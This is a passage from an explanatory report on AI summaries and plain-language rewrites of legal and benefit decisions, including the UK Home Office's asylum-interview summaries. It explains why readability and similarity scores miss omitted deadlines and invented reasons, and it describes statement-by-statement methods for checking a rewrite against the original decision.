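All the models that wrote summaries in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date for the best current models. The closest recent evidence is Dou and colleagues' January 2026 evaluation of lawsuit summaries by 12 leading models, which often worked from case files longer than 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words). The models were more likely to leave out key information than to invent it. They did well on simple items such as filing dates and badly on rarer ones such as settlements, and they got worse as the files grew longer.

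That result is encouraging about invention, but the study did not replicate either earlier one. Its files were very long, which makes omission likely and gives a model little need to invent. With a short letter, omission is less likely and the model has less to draw on, so it has more need to invent. The checklist also did not test whether a model had joined two true facts with a "because" of its own. An agency could test this cheaply by taking a hundred of its own letters, removing the sentence that gives the reason, and counting how many plain-language versions supplied one anyway.

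The older results also matter because agencies do not always use the newest models. The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, runs two AI tools on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group.

### The Home Office's interview summaries

One of those tools summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims, rather than simplifying decisions for the people who receive them. It is still relevant because specialists checked how often the model's restatement of an official document failed, and because the summaries affect the reasons for a decision before anyone has written them.

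The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 decision makers used AI summaries of transcripts and 15 worked without them; in the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. Specialists checked every summary before a decision maker saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office did not separate the two faults, so the figure does not show how often the summaries contained invented content.

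Decision makers with summaries spent 23 minutes less on average reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32 per cent. Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups. That is reassuring about the summaries that passed the check, but the other 9 per cent never reached a decision maker. To keep the pilot simple, the summaries had no references to the transcript, so users could not easily trace a statement back to it. In a survey with 26 responses, about six users (23 per cent) were not fully confident in what they read.

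All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, but the 2024 requirement to check every summary did not continue. Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July, according to Open Rights Group, which also reports a higher error rate in these samples than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the figures as 45 failures among 203 summaries, or 22 per cent. This rate and the pilot's may not measure quite the same thing, because the Home Office has not published its marking form and nobody outside it knows how it chose the sample.

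Open Rights Group is campaigning for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and some of its claims go further than its evidence. It says the summaries had "no quality assurance", but also reports that experts checked 0.3 per cent of them. The Home Office says that the summary replaces no step in the process and that decision makers still work from the transcript. None of the decision makers interviewed in the pilot thought the summaries had influenced them, though people are poor judges of what influences them.

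If a summary misreports what someone said at interview, an official could find their account inconsistent and give that as a reason for refusal. An accurate plain-language version would repeat that reason, so comparing it with the decision would reveal nothing wrong. Only the claimant could spot the error, but Illingworth points out that claimants are allowed to correct the interview record and never see the summary.

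### The refusal that cited a missing policy note

A decision can also give a reason that has no basis. In July 2026 a UK tribunal considered the claim of a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child. She described a forced marriage in childhood, rape and years of violence, and feared that her husband would kill her if she returned. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the Home Office's refusal letter relied on a country policy note dated July 2021, which supposedly showed that Morocco offered enough protection to women in her position. The judge found that no such note existed.

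In a similar case, Canada's Federal Court found that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation in taking away a man's refugee status (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). A phantom citation does not prove that software wrote it, since people also copy references wrongly. In the Moroccan case, the judge alleged that AI had been used.

The Moroccan case did not involve a simplified decision either, but it illustrates what simplification can remove. "The Home Office thinks Morocco can protect you" would be a fair and readable version of the reason in the refusal letter, but nobody could have checked it. A plain-language version can often drop a routine legal citation, but when an outcome depends on a named piece of evidence, it should keep the name and date so that a lawyer can look for the document.

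## What readability and similarity scores show

A model can add a reason or omit a deadline in one sentence of a long text, and only a careful reader will notice. Most studies of legal simplification cover too many texts for careful reading, so they rely on automatic scores. The four most common are Flesch, which estimates how easy a text is to read, and ROUGE, BERTScore and SARI, which compare the wording of texts. All four are easy to compute and repeatable, but a version can score well on them and still contain an error that causes the reader to lose a hearing.

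### How the scores work

The Flesch score needs only one text. For English the formula is:

> Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A high score means short sentences and short words. Most texts score between 0 (very hard) and 100 (very easy), but hard ones can score below zero. Mielke and Wolff's *Verständliche Rechtstexte mit Hilfe großer Sprachmodelle?* reports a score of −5 for the first five sections of a German law on legal services. The version of the formula for Brazilian Portuguese starts from 248.835 because Portuguese words have more syllables than English words, so scores in different languages are not comparable.

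ROUGE takes two texts, the version under test and a reference text, and counts what they share. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

> Recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
>
> Precision = shared words ÷ words in the version
>
> F-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a model's text shares with a reference text, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. A high value means the texts use many of the same words. The reference can be a summary written by a person, but few people have written plain versions of court decisions. Researchers therefore often use the decision itself as the reference, in which case a perfect score means the model copied the decision.

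BERTScore also compares two texts, but it can match different words with similar meanings. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. For each word in one text, the software finds the word in the other with the most similar numbers, then averages these similarities. It does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages as ROUGE does. "Stop" can therefore match "terminate", which ROUGE would count as a miss. A high score means that most words in each text have a close counterpart in the other. It does not mean that the version is simpler, because a hard word and its easy synonym count as nearly the same, as *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) notes.

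SARI ("System output Against References and against the Input"; *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, 2026) measures how closely a model's edits to an original text match those in at least one simplification by a person. It compares the words and short phrases that the model and the person kept, deleted and added. A high score means that their edits were similar. *LENS* (2022) criticises SARI for lowering the score for a good synonym if the person chose another word.

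SARI is also hard to use for agencies that lack the time to rewrite letters themselves. If they use AI for that reason, they have no human-written versions to serve as references. And if the person who wrote a reference left out the appeal notice, a model would get a better score for leaving it out as well.

### How one added word reverses a right

Suppose a model rewrites "You may ask for a hearing within 90 days" as "You may not ask for a hearing within 90 days". All nine original words are still there, so recall is 9 ÷ 9, or 1. The new sentence has ten words, so precision is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. The ROUGE-1 F-score, which combines the two, is 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.95, although the meaning is reversed. ROUGE-2 falls only to 0.82, because seven of the eight pairs of adjacent words survive.

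Adding "not" raises the Flesch score from 84.9 to 86.7, because the one-syllable word lowers the average number of syllables per word enough to outweigh the effect of the longer sentence.

A good simplification can score far worse on ROUGE. If the notice is dated 2 March, as in the invented example, "You can appeal until 31 May" is correct and easier to act on. But it shares only "you" and "may" with the original, for an F-score of 0.27. The match on "may" is accidental, because ROUGE software normally ignores capital letters and so counts the month and the verb as the same word.

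*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) had already listed both faults, high scores for opposite meanings and low scores for good paraphrases. BERTScore does better with paraphrases, but not with opposites. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier test in which BERTScore and a similar measure stayed high for sentences that differed by a negation. SARI would drop a little for an added "not", but it would drop by the same amount for an added "please".

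The best evidence on legal text comes from *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026). Baral made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety, changing their legal effect. One edit replaced "doit" (must) with "peut" (may). Others removed a "not", multiplied an amount by ten or swapped "before" and "after". On average, 93 per cent of the wording stayed the same. BERTScore gave the altered sentences 0.98, on a scale where an identical sentence gets 1 and an unrelated one 0.19. The six other similarity measures of this type that Baral tested were little better at detecting the changes. The 13 measures in the study were worst at detecting swaps of the insurer and the insured, which change who owes the money.

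Baral did not ask lawyers to confirm that each edit changed the legal meaning, but replacing "must" with "may" almost certainly does. Because the edits were planted one at a time, they cannot show how often models make such mistakes, only that a high score is no evidence that a model has avoided them.

### Readable versions with errors

Readability scores are calculated from the simplified text alone, so they can't show whether it keeps the original's meaning. In an early test of ChatGPT, Mielke and Wolff used it to simplify part of a 2021 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about Smartlaw, an online service that generates contracts. A key question was whether the software acted in a specific ("konkret") legal matter. GPT-4 cut the passage from 488 words to 161 and dropped "konkret". Mielke, the president of a regional court, and Wolff doubted that the result still captured the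 core of the passage. The simplified version had a Flesch score of 25, against 24 for the original.

The score was also a poor guide to readability here. Mielke and Wolff found that the AI versions had clearly shorter sentences, but the online tool they used counted 39 sentences of about 12 words each in the original and only nine of about 20 words each in the GPT-3.5 version. It probably counted the full stops in citations and abbreviations as sentence endings. The tool also applied the English formula to German, whose long compound words lower the score. A court that wants to score its judgments should first remove the citations and use a formula made for its own language.

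In *Simplifying Administrative Texts for Plain Language using LLM*, Holanda, Magalhães and colleagues compared 11 models on ten notices that the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil had published for students, such as calls for scholarship applications. Phi-3, a small open model, had the best average Flesch score, 76.9 against 51.5 for the originals. But seven of its ten texts failed because they were unintelligible, repeated the instructions or contained more than three paragraphs in English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such failures and scored 74.3, so anyone choosing by Flesch score alone would have picked the wrong model.

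Five university staff and students then compared two notices with versions simplified by a better open model, Phi-4. All five found the first version at least slightly clearer than the original, and four found the second clearer. One lecturer noticed a sentence with wrong information in the second simplified version. The same lecturer also found a mistake in the original while reading the simplified version, a small benefit that the scores would not measure.

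Averages of people's ratings can hide errors too. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, had four models explain 60 articles of Vietnamese law to lay readers, twice each. Twenty articles came from each of the penal code, the civil code and the land law. Five law students rated the accuracy of the explanations and marked every error, and 253 people without legal training rated how readable the explanations were.

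Claude 3 Opus came first for accuracy, with 4.71 out of 5, and second for readability, with 4.78. But the students found 196 errors in its 120 explanations, more than for any other model. Grok-1 scored lower for accuracy, at 4.39, but had only 89 errors. This can happen because most of an explanation's marks come from stating the main rule correctly, and because clarity made up a fifth of the "accuracy" score. Each of the four models omitted exceptions between 19 and 23 times, and an exception may be the only part of a rule that helps a particular reader.

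All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are out of date, but the problem with averages still applies. The most common error was an example with the wrong legal result. Le asked for an example in every explanation, so an agency can reduce this risk by not asking for one.

### Whether lower similarity means lost meaning

Making a text easier to read usually makes it less similar to the original. In *Evaluating the Simplification of Brazilian Legal Rulings in LLMs*, Paula and Camilo (2024) asked two models to rewrite 10,000 extracts from São Paulo state court rulings at five reading levels, from upper secondary school down to fifth grade. Between the hardest and easiest levels, the BERTScore fell from 78.1 to 72.0 out of 100 for Meta's Llama 3 and from 72.8 to 67.8 for Sabiá-2, a Brazilian model. Paula and Camilo concluded that simpler wording makes it harder to preserve the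 main points.

One of their own examples suggests that this is only partly right. A judge had written that the claim should succeed. A version for older pupils said the case "should be decided in favor of the plaintiff", which is the same outcome. A version for seventh grade said the case "goes well for the plaintiff", which sounds as if the case is still going on. Both versions change the judge's wording, which can lower a similarity score, but only the second loses meaning.

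Sansão and Leles (2026), in *LinguagemSimples*, provide better evidence because they counted errors as well as computing scores. They tested 16 techniques on 100 decisions of Brazil's Supreme Court about consumer, family and social security matters. Fifteen techniques combined seven language models with up to three kinds of prompt. The other applied fixed rules that replaced 30 legal terms, split long sentences and made passive sentences active. The original decisions averaged 527 words and a Flesch score of 39.7. GPT-5.4 Mini compared every AI version with its original and marked five types of error. The table covers the fixed rules and six of the 15 language-model techniques, and its last two columns give the number of decisions affected out of 100.

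| Technique | Flesch gain | BERTScore | Altered or invented values | Lost conditions or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | −1.6 | 0.99 | Not judged | Not judged |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt without examples | +13.6 | 0.75 | 45 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | +17.6 | 0.71 | 7 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +16.4 | 0.70 | 19 | 47 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, prompt without examples | +23.3 | 0.68 | 24 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompt with examples | +24.3 | 0.67 | 34 | 63 |
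| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +21.7 | 0.65 | 18 | 66 |

The fixed rules had almost perfect similarity because they changed almost nothing, and their output was slightly harder to read than the original. Among the models, Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest BERTScore, and Sansão and Leles suggest that it may be good enough where fidelity matters most, such as in tools for legal professionals. Their own error counts are strong evidence against this. Qwen changed or invented a deadline, amount, age or percentage in 45 of 100 decisions, while GPT-5.4, which had a lower BERTScore, did so in seven.

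Across all 15 set-ups, the correlation between BERTScore and the number of decisions with altered values works out at about 0.34, so higher similarity went with slightly more errors. Without the three Qwen set-ups, it is about −0.31. Because its direction depends on whether one small model is included, the correlation is no basis for choosing a tool.

There is probably some real trade-off between readability and keeping the meaning. The set-ups that raised the Flesch score by more than 22 points lost a condition or exception in 51 to 69 decisions. GPT-5.4 raised the score less, kept most of the original length, and lost a condition or exception in 34. But Qwen with a step-by-step prompt raised the score by only 7.2 points and still lost a condition or exception in 64 decisions. How good the model was seems to have mattered at least as much as how far it simplified.

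The error counts should also be treated with caution, because the model that counted the errors was one of the models being tested and no person checked its findings. Elsewhere, Sansão and Leles mention invented information in two of the 1,600 simplified texts, but their table adds up to 446 cases of altered or invented values. They do not explain the difference.

A lawyer might also have caught an error in one of Sansão and Leles's examples. According to the Supreme Court's headnote, the short official summary, public bodies have no immunity from social security contributions on the pay of elected politicians. In the DeepSeek version they quote, the town hall "does not need to pay" the employer's contribution, which appears to reverse the ruling. Sansão and Leles describe this version as direct and fault it only for leaving out the general rule the court laid down.

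When a model writes an explanation from scratch, new wording can also lower similarity scores without any loss of meaning. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared AI-written reasons for Romanian bills with the official ones. A similarity score based on word meanings had a correlation of −0.04 with a judge's ratings of how close the two sets of reasons were. ROUGE-1 correlated better with the ratings, at 0.42, but still loosely.

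In *Decode the Law*, Rabbani, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 6,000 pairs of original and simplified legal passages, combining BERTScore, ROUGE and SARI with a separate score for invented content. Models with extra training on such pairs did much better than models that only saw examples in the prompt. Part of that advantage could be stylistic, because a model picks up the wording of the pairs it trains on, which raises its similarity scores whether or not it becomes more accurate. The score for invented content is therefore more relevant to whether the decisions keep their meaning.

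### Who checked the meaning

| Study | Texts | Checks by people | Appeal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mielke and Wolff | Parts of a German statute, a judgment and an article | The two researchers, one of them a judge | No |
| Paula and Camilo | 10,000 extracts from Brazilian rulings | None | No, the extracts contain only reasoning |
| Sansão and Leles | 100 Brazilian Supreme Court decisions | No lawyers or lay readers, only an AI judge and the researchers' own examples | No separate check |
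| Holanda and colleagues | Ten Brazilian university notices | Five staff and students gave opinions on two notices | No |
| Rabbani and colleagues | Over 6,000 pairs of legal passages | None in the abstract, which lists only automatic scores | Not in the abstract |
| Le | 60 articles of Vietnamese law | Five law students checked accuracy, and 253 lay people rated readability | No, the texts are statutes |

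None of these studies used benefit letters, where the appeal notice matters most. Sansão and Leles came closest to the issue, warning that a person could make a bad decision if a plain-language version omits the time limit for an appeal, but they did not count such omissions. A study of letters could count them with the same software and one extra question for each text.

The lay readers in these studies also gave opinions about clarity, but nobody tested their understanding. A reader could find "You may not ask for a hearing within 90 days" clear even if the original decision allowed a request within that time.

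### What the scores are good for

The best argument for these scores is that they can be used on very large numbers of texts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) evaluated about 11,000 free-text answers, far too many for experts to mark. It treated ROUGE and BERTScore as supporting evidence, because they measure resemblance to a reference answer and not legal correctness. An agency that sends thousands of letters a day also has too many texts for experts to check, and scoring a letter costs almost nothing.

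Scores are good at catching gross failures, which an agency would want to find before a person spends time on the text. One of Qwen's texts in the Brazilian study repeated itself endlessly and ran to more than 50,000 characters. Its Flesch score fell by 778.6 points, which cut the model's average gain from 13.6 points to 5.4 until Sansão and Leles replaced the text. The Flesch score missed Phi-3's pages of English, but a count of foreign words caught them, with a share of 0.29 against 0.004 in the originals. A ROUGE score near 1 shows that the model has hardly changed the decision's wording.

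Readability scores can also show that a rewrite is needed. A readability expert's estimate helped convince the court in *David v. Heckler* that most recipients could not understand the insurer's letters. An agency could score all its templates in an afternoon and rewrite the worst ones first. It could also watch for a sudden drop in readability after a supplier updates its model.

Even comparing lengths is useful. Baral tested what best predicted the average ratings that five law students had given simplified insurance sentences for Beauchemin and colleagues. The difference in length between the original and the simplified sentence had a correlation of 0.64 with the rating, against 0.29 and 0.48 for two kinds of BERTScore. The students took off a point for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which makes a text shorter. A version much shorter than usual is therefore worth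 checking. But a short version is not necessarily bad, because some letters consist mostly of standard wording that a faithful version can drop.

An agency should work out which scores are usual for its own letters, using versions that people have checked and approved. Published scores are little help because they depend on the scoring tool. In the Brazilian study, the same GPT-5.4 texts got a BERTScore of 0.71 with a multilingual version of BERT and 0.64 with one trained on Portuguese.

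Baral recommends using automatic scores to decide which clauses people should review first, and never to certify that a text is safe to publish. That is sensible, but reviewing clauses in order of similarity score can do harm. If staff start with the lowest scores and stop when the day ends, they will read "You can appeal until 31 May" early and may never reach the sentence with the added "not". Staff have good reason to reject a version with a bad score or read it closely, but they still need to read versions with good scores. Some newer measures, such as JUDGEBERT, are designed to detect changed meaning directly, but an agency that has only the four common scores still needs someone to compare each letter with the decision.

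## Checking each statement against the decision

Checking the plain version against the list of content units finds omissions but not invented reasons. A full comparison therefore also needs a pass that checks each statement in the plain version against the decision.

### Scoring the invented notice

In the first pass, the checker splits the plain version into statements, each small enough to be right or wrong by itself, and decides whether the decision backs it up. Simple arithmetic, such as working out 31 May from the date of the invented SNAP notice, counts as backing. In the second pass, the checker takes each content unit and decides whether it appears in the plain version with all its values and conditions right. Each pass produces a score:

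> Support = statements that the decision backs up ÷ all statements in the plain version
>
> Coverage = content units that appear correctly in the plain version ÷ all content units in the decision

Suppose a model turns the notice into these eight statements.

| Statement in the plain version | Matching unit in the notice | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Your SNAP benefit is going down, not ending | 1 | Yes |
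| You will get $168 a month instead of $291 | 2 | Yes |
| The change starts on 1 April | 3 | Yes |
| The reason is that your household now earns $1,450 a month | 4 | Yes |
| You told us about the higher earnings late | None | No |
| You can ask for a hearing if you disagree | 6 | Yes |
| You must ask by 31 May | 7 | Yes |
| Send your request to the Office of Hearings, Room 4, County Building, and ask County Legal Aid for free help | 10 | Yes |

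The notice supports seven of the eight statements, so support is 0.875. Those seven match seven of the ten units, so coverage is 0.7. The plain-language version leaves out the rule about earnings, the chance to keep $291 by asking for a hearing before 1 April, and the warning about repayment.

The version should fail even though its scores look respectable. A reader who plans to ask for a hearing in May will lose $123 a month without knowing there was a choice. A reader who asks in March may keep the $291 by default and then face a debt without warning. The invented statement may also lead the reader to bring proof of when they reported their earnings instead of checking whether the $1,450 is right.

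### Why critical units need a pass-or-fail rule

Both scores weight every item equally. A version that dropped only the rule about earnings would have a coverage of 9/10, and so would one that dropped only the condition for keeping $291. No coverage cut-off can separate these two versions, even though the first omission would matter little to the reader and the second could cost them food money.

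True but useless sentences can also inflate support. Adding two, such as "This letter is about SNAP", would raise the score of the version above from 0.875 to 0.9 without correcting anything. The score also depends on how the checker splits the text. If the model had written "because you told us late that you earn $1,450", a lenient checker working sentence by sentence might accept the whole statement.

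A version should therefore fail if it has an unsupported statement or if any critical unit is missing or altered, whatever its scores. The scores are still useful for comparing tools across many texts. In Dou and colleagues' evaluation of lawsuit summaries, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6 per cent and a recall of 55.3 per cent, and the lower recall showed that omission was the bigger problem. Their precision is stricter than support because they compared each summary with an expert's, so a true fact that the expert had left out counted as a mismatch.

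People who give a summary one overall verdict do not seem to apply the strict rule that a single false sentence makes it unfaithful, even when that is the official definition. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful under that definition. Five open models judged each sentence separately. In two collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

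Human labellers had accepted some summaries in which all five models flagged a sentence. An annotator then reread some of these summaries and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. A further test found unsupported details inside single sentences that labellers had accepted. An official who reads a plain-language letter and ticks "accurate" is doing much the same task as those labellers, so the form should have a separate box for each critical unit.

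### Entailment models

An entailment model is a small language model trained to estimate the probabilities that text B follows from text A, contradicts it, or does neither. The test for support uses the decision as A and one statement from the plain version as B. The test for coverage uses the plain version as A and one content unit as B. The model should label the claim about late reporting "neither".

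*Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials in this way. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. This is the support formula, with software judging whether each sentence is supported. The researchers ran the entailment model on their own device, which is useful for an agency that is not allowed to send case letters to an outside company.

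Entailment models and similar checkers can change their scores after harmless rewording, which is a serious weakness for checking plain-language versions because they are meant to reword the decision. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six automatic checkers on long texts, including summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments. GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways that should not change the facts, such as simplifying them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one. A reliable checker would have given the same score before and after the edits.

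The scores of a checker called AlignScore fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased the court summaries, shortened them further or reworded them with a negation that kept the meaning. MiniCheck was much steadier but also less reliable with negation, especially in the legal texts. Good plain-language letters often use negation, as in "going down, not ending". The researchers checked GPT-4o's edits only with another entailment model, so a few of the drops may reflect real changes in meaning.

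Long decisions cause a separate problem because many of these checkers cannot process a whole judgment. Software first finds the source sentences that most resemble the statement, and the checker tests the statement against those. When Mujahid and colleagues added the two neighbouring sentences on each side of those retrieved, AlignScore's average on the same court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. With a pass mark of 0.5, that change alone would move an average summary from a fail to a pass. Statements that condensed many passages also scored lower than specific ones. In *Re B*, a checker that retrieved only paragraph 112 would miss paragraph 116, where the judge went further in the parents' favour. A one-page benefit letter avoids this problem because the checker can process all of it.

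### Questions answered from both texts

Another method is to write questions from one text and try to answer them from the other. Questions written from the decision test coverage. For example, "What happens to the benefit before the hearing?" has an answer in the notice but none in the plain version above. Questions written from the plain version test support. "When did the household report its earnings?" has an answer there but none in the notice. A person can interpret such a mismatch immediately, unlike a probability.

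A Princeton senior thesis, *LLMs for Legal and Linguistic Accessibility* (2025), used a question-answering check on Hindi summaries of English-language Indian judgments. The check showed that the models tended to make errors when restating the court's reasoning, although the summaries had scored well on ROUGE and BERTScore. The models were small and are now old, so the result is better evidence that the check is useful than that current summaries contain the same errors.

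The method depends on asking the right questions. Software that writes its own questions may cover names and dates but not the $291. The answering model may also supply the 90-day appeal deadline for SNAP households from its training data, even if the plain version omits it. A checker can reduce both risks by writing the questions from the list of critical units and having the model quote the sentence that contains each answer. Dou and colleagues' evaluator similarly records the supporting text for every value it extracts.

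### A language model as the judge

A general language model can also do either pass if given both texts and an instruction. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven leading models on the support pass, using 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. A model wrote 849 accurate claims about the decisions, in the style of the short notes that lawyers add after a citation. It then made them inaccurate in seven ways, for a total of 3,396 claims.

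Four of the seven changes contradicted the decision. The model swapped one name for another from the same case, reversed the outcome, altered a condition ("admissible if" became "admissible regardless of"), or credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. The other three added something the decision did not contain, such as a precedent, an argument the court had supposedly declined to address, or a plausible detail like a filing date.

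The AI judges read each decision in full and labelled every claim as supported, refuted or not found. The strongest reached an accuracy of 0.97. Across the models, claims with no support in the decision were harder to detect than claims the decision contradicted, and invented precedents caused the largest drop in performance. Most invented reasons, such as "You told us late", are plausible but unsupported, so they belong to the harder group.

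Even a score of 0.97 leaves people a lot of work, because a letter contains many units. A checker that was wrong about 3 per cent of units, with independent mistakes, would raise at least one false alarm on about 24 per cent of faultless letters with nine critical units. An agency can tolerate that if a person only has to look at the flagged unit. Missed errors are worse because nobody looks at them again.

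Demir and Canbaz's test does not cover omissions, since each claim is already on the page. Fox and colleagues found that rewording the instruction, taking votes and automatic prompt tuning did not make AI judges useful at finding missing facts in medical notes. Listing the facts first did help, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. They built this procedure in two forms:

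| | Several steps | One long instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6 per cent | 36.9 per cent |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| Cost per note | About ten times higher | Lower |

The form with several steps identifies the missing fact and how serious the omission is, so a reviewer can check a flag quickly. Both forms miss most omissions, which would be unacceptable for appeal deadlines. A benefit letter should be easier to check because it has about ten units, compared with 25 or more in the medical consultations, and people can list the units once for a whole template. Nobody seems to have tested this on benefit letters.

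*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness when researchers deleted parts of a text, and models had more trouble identifying the missing parts when there were fewer of them. A letter with one missing line is therefore a difficult case. Models did much better when a placeholder marked the gap. An agency could get the same effect by giving the writing model a form with a fixed heading for each critical unit. Ordinary software could then detect a blank under a heading such as "Your benefit while you wait".

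In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) automated both passes for AI-written legal arguments. A model listed the factors in each argument, and the researchers compared them with the factors in the case materials. The eight writing models scored over 90 per cent on avoiding invented factors but often left out relevant ones. When the cases had no factors in common, most models produced an argument even though they had been told to stop. A model is in a similar position when it has to explain an official refusal with no stated reason.

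AI judges do worse with broad questions. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), older open models judged whether extracted passages were enough to explain the outcomes of 30 European Court of Human Rights cases. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly no better than fair, and their verdicts on the same document often conflicted. The sample is small, but these results are a reason to ask whether a text contains a particular condition rather than whether its explanation is adequate. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, describes a similar approach in which researchers split long legal answers into small "legal data points" because this is closer to how lawyers look for errors and omissions.

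Even matching two short facts is hard for AI models. Dou and colleagues spent 160 hours collecting human answers to test their own evaluator. For items with one value, a model had to decide whether two entries were equal, whether they were different, or whether one contained the other. Five models agreed with people in 57 to 74 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 agreed least often. Ordinary software is safer for checking amounts and dates. It can confirm that "$291" and "1 April" both appear in the plain-language version, so the AI judge only has to decide whether the version connects them correctly.

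### JUDGEBERT

Beauchemin and colleagues built JUDGEBERT to check whether simplified French legal text keeps its legal meaning. They took passages of one to five sentences from standard Quebec car and home insurance forms, kept those that were hard to read, and had GPT-4 Turbo simplify them. Five law students rated 297 pairs of original and simplified passages.

For each pair, a student chose a band: 1 for plainly wrong, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 7 to 10 for accurate. The student then started at the top of that band and took off a point for every invention, omission, inconsistent term or factual mismatch. Three students gave average ratings between 7.3 and 8, while the other two averaged below 4.4. Beauchemin and colleagues used the mean of all five as the correct answer, which hides the students' disagreement about how strict to be.

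JUDGEBERT is a French model similar to BERT, trained on 60 per cent of the pairs to predict the mean rating. On pairs kept back for testing, its scores correlated at 0.74 with the students' ratings, against 0.46 for BERTScore, the next best measure. Its typical error was 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. The comparison favours JUDGEBERT somewhat, because most of the other measures used English models on French text. One of them, the question-answering measure QuestEval, had a correlation of −0.05, which may be due more to the language mismatch than to the method.

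Beauchemin and colleagues also ran two sanity tests, which required a measure to score identical sentences at least 99 per cent and unrelated ones at most 1 per cent. They took the unrelated pairs from two Quebec statutes on motoring so that the sentences would share some vocabulary. The first version of JUDGEBERT failed both tests on every pair. They then trained another version with 594 extra pairs of identical or unrelated sentences. It passed both tests on every pair, which no other measure did, and its correlation with the ratings rose to 0.97.

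The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because that version's test set also included easy pairs of this kind. BERTScore, which had no extra training, rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same set. The 0.74 is the better guide, but it is not far above the 0.64 that Baral got from differences in sentence length alone, though the two scores probably come from different test pairs.

JUDGEBERT also never scored a pair above the students' mean, while BERTScore did so for 82 per cent of pairs. Beauchemin and colleagues reasonably prefer a measure that is too strict to one that is too lenient. But JUDGEBERT's result is surprising, because a model that learns to match an average normally scores some pairs too high and others too low. Someone should replicate it on new text.

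An agency could not use JUDGEBERT as it stands on SNAP letters. It was trained only on French insurance clauses, reads each passage out of context, and gives a score without identifying the error. A lost exclusion may lower the score by one point out of ten, the same as an inconsistent term, so the score, like any average, can hide a serious error. The two sanity tests are worth borrowing, since any checker that fails them is unfit for use.

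### Checking the rules as well as the letter

Finding an error in the decision letter itself requires checking the letter against the rules, not just comparing the plain-language version with it. In a University of Maryland master's thesis, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny (2025) tested official reasons against the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP.

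Sunny first arranged the concepts in the state's manual, such as income, residence and student status, in a knowledge graph, a network of related concepts. A language model then translated the rules into logical statements, such as "if income is above the limit, the applicant is not eligible", and did the same with the reasons in a notice. Finally, a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once, checked the notice's reasons against the facts of the case and the relevant rules. If they conflicted, it listed the rules in conflict.

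The test used 43 published hearing decisions in which applicants had challenged a county. In 42 of them, the solver's result matched the judge's ruling on whether the county's reason was legal. The solver was worse at identifying the exact rule a reason had broken, with F-scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, partly because it picked neighbouring clauses instead of the correct one. On three sample rules, OpenAI's o1 successfully translated the rules into logic in 93 per cent of attempts with a strict template and 7 per cent with a minimal instruction.

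The reasons in this test came from the counties' own notices, as the hearing decisions reported them. Sunny used the notices as a stand-in for the output of an opaque automated system and did not test AI simplifications. The score of 42 out of 43 therefore shows that checking short official reasons against rules can work on a small, selected set of cases.

As Sunny acknowledges, a reason that is lawful but untrue would pass a rule check. Benefit programmes have rules about reporting changes, so "you told us late" could pass even though the county never gave that reason. Only comparing the statement with the letter would catch the error.

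The rules also need checking after translation. The manual requires a household's gross income to be at or below a limit, but under the rule in the thesis's reference version, any applicant with income at or below the limit is eligible. A household with a low income but too much in savings would therefore qualify. This error did little damage in the test, which may be because the solver loads only the rules that seem relevant to the stated reason.

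An agency should check the letter against the program's rules before simplifying it, so that staff can correct any errors in the official text. Checking deadlines may not require a solver, because ordinary software could compare each letter with a short table of fixed values, such as 90 days to request a SNAP hearing, and flag any letter with a different number.

### Planting errors to test the checker

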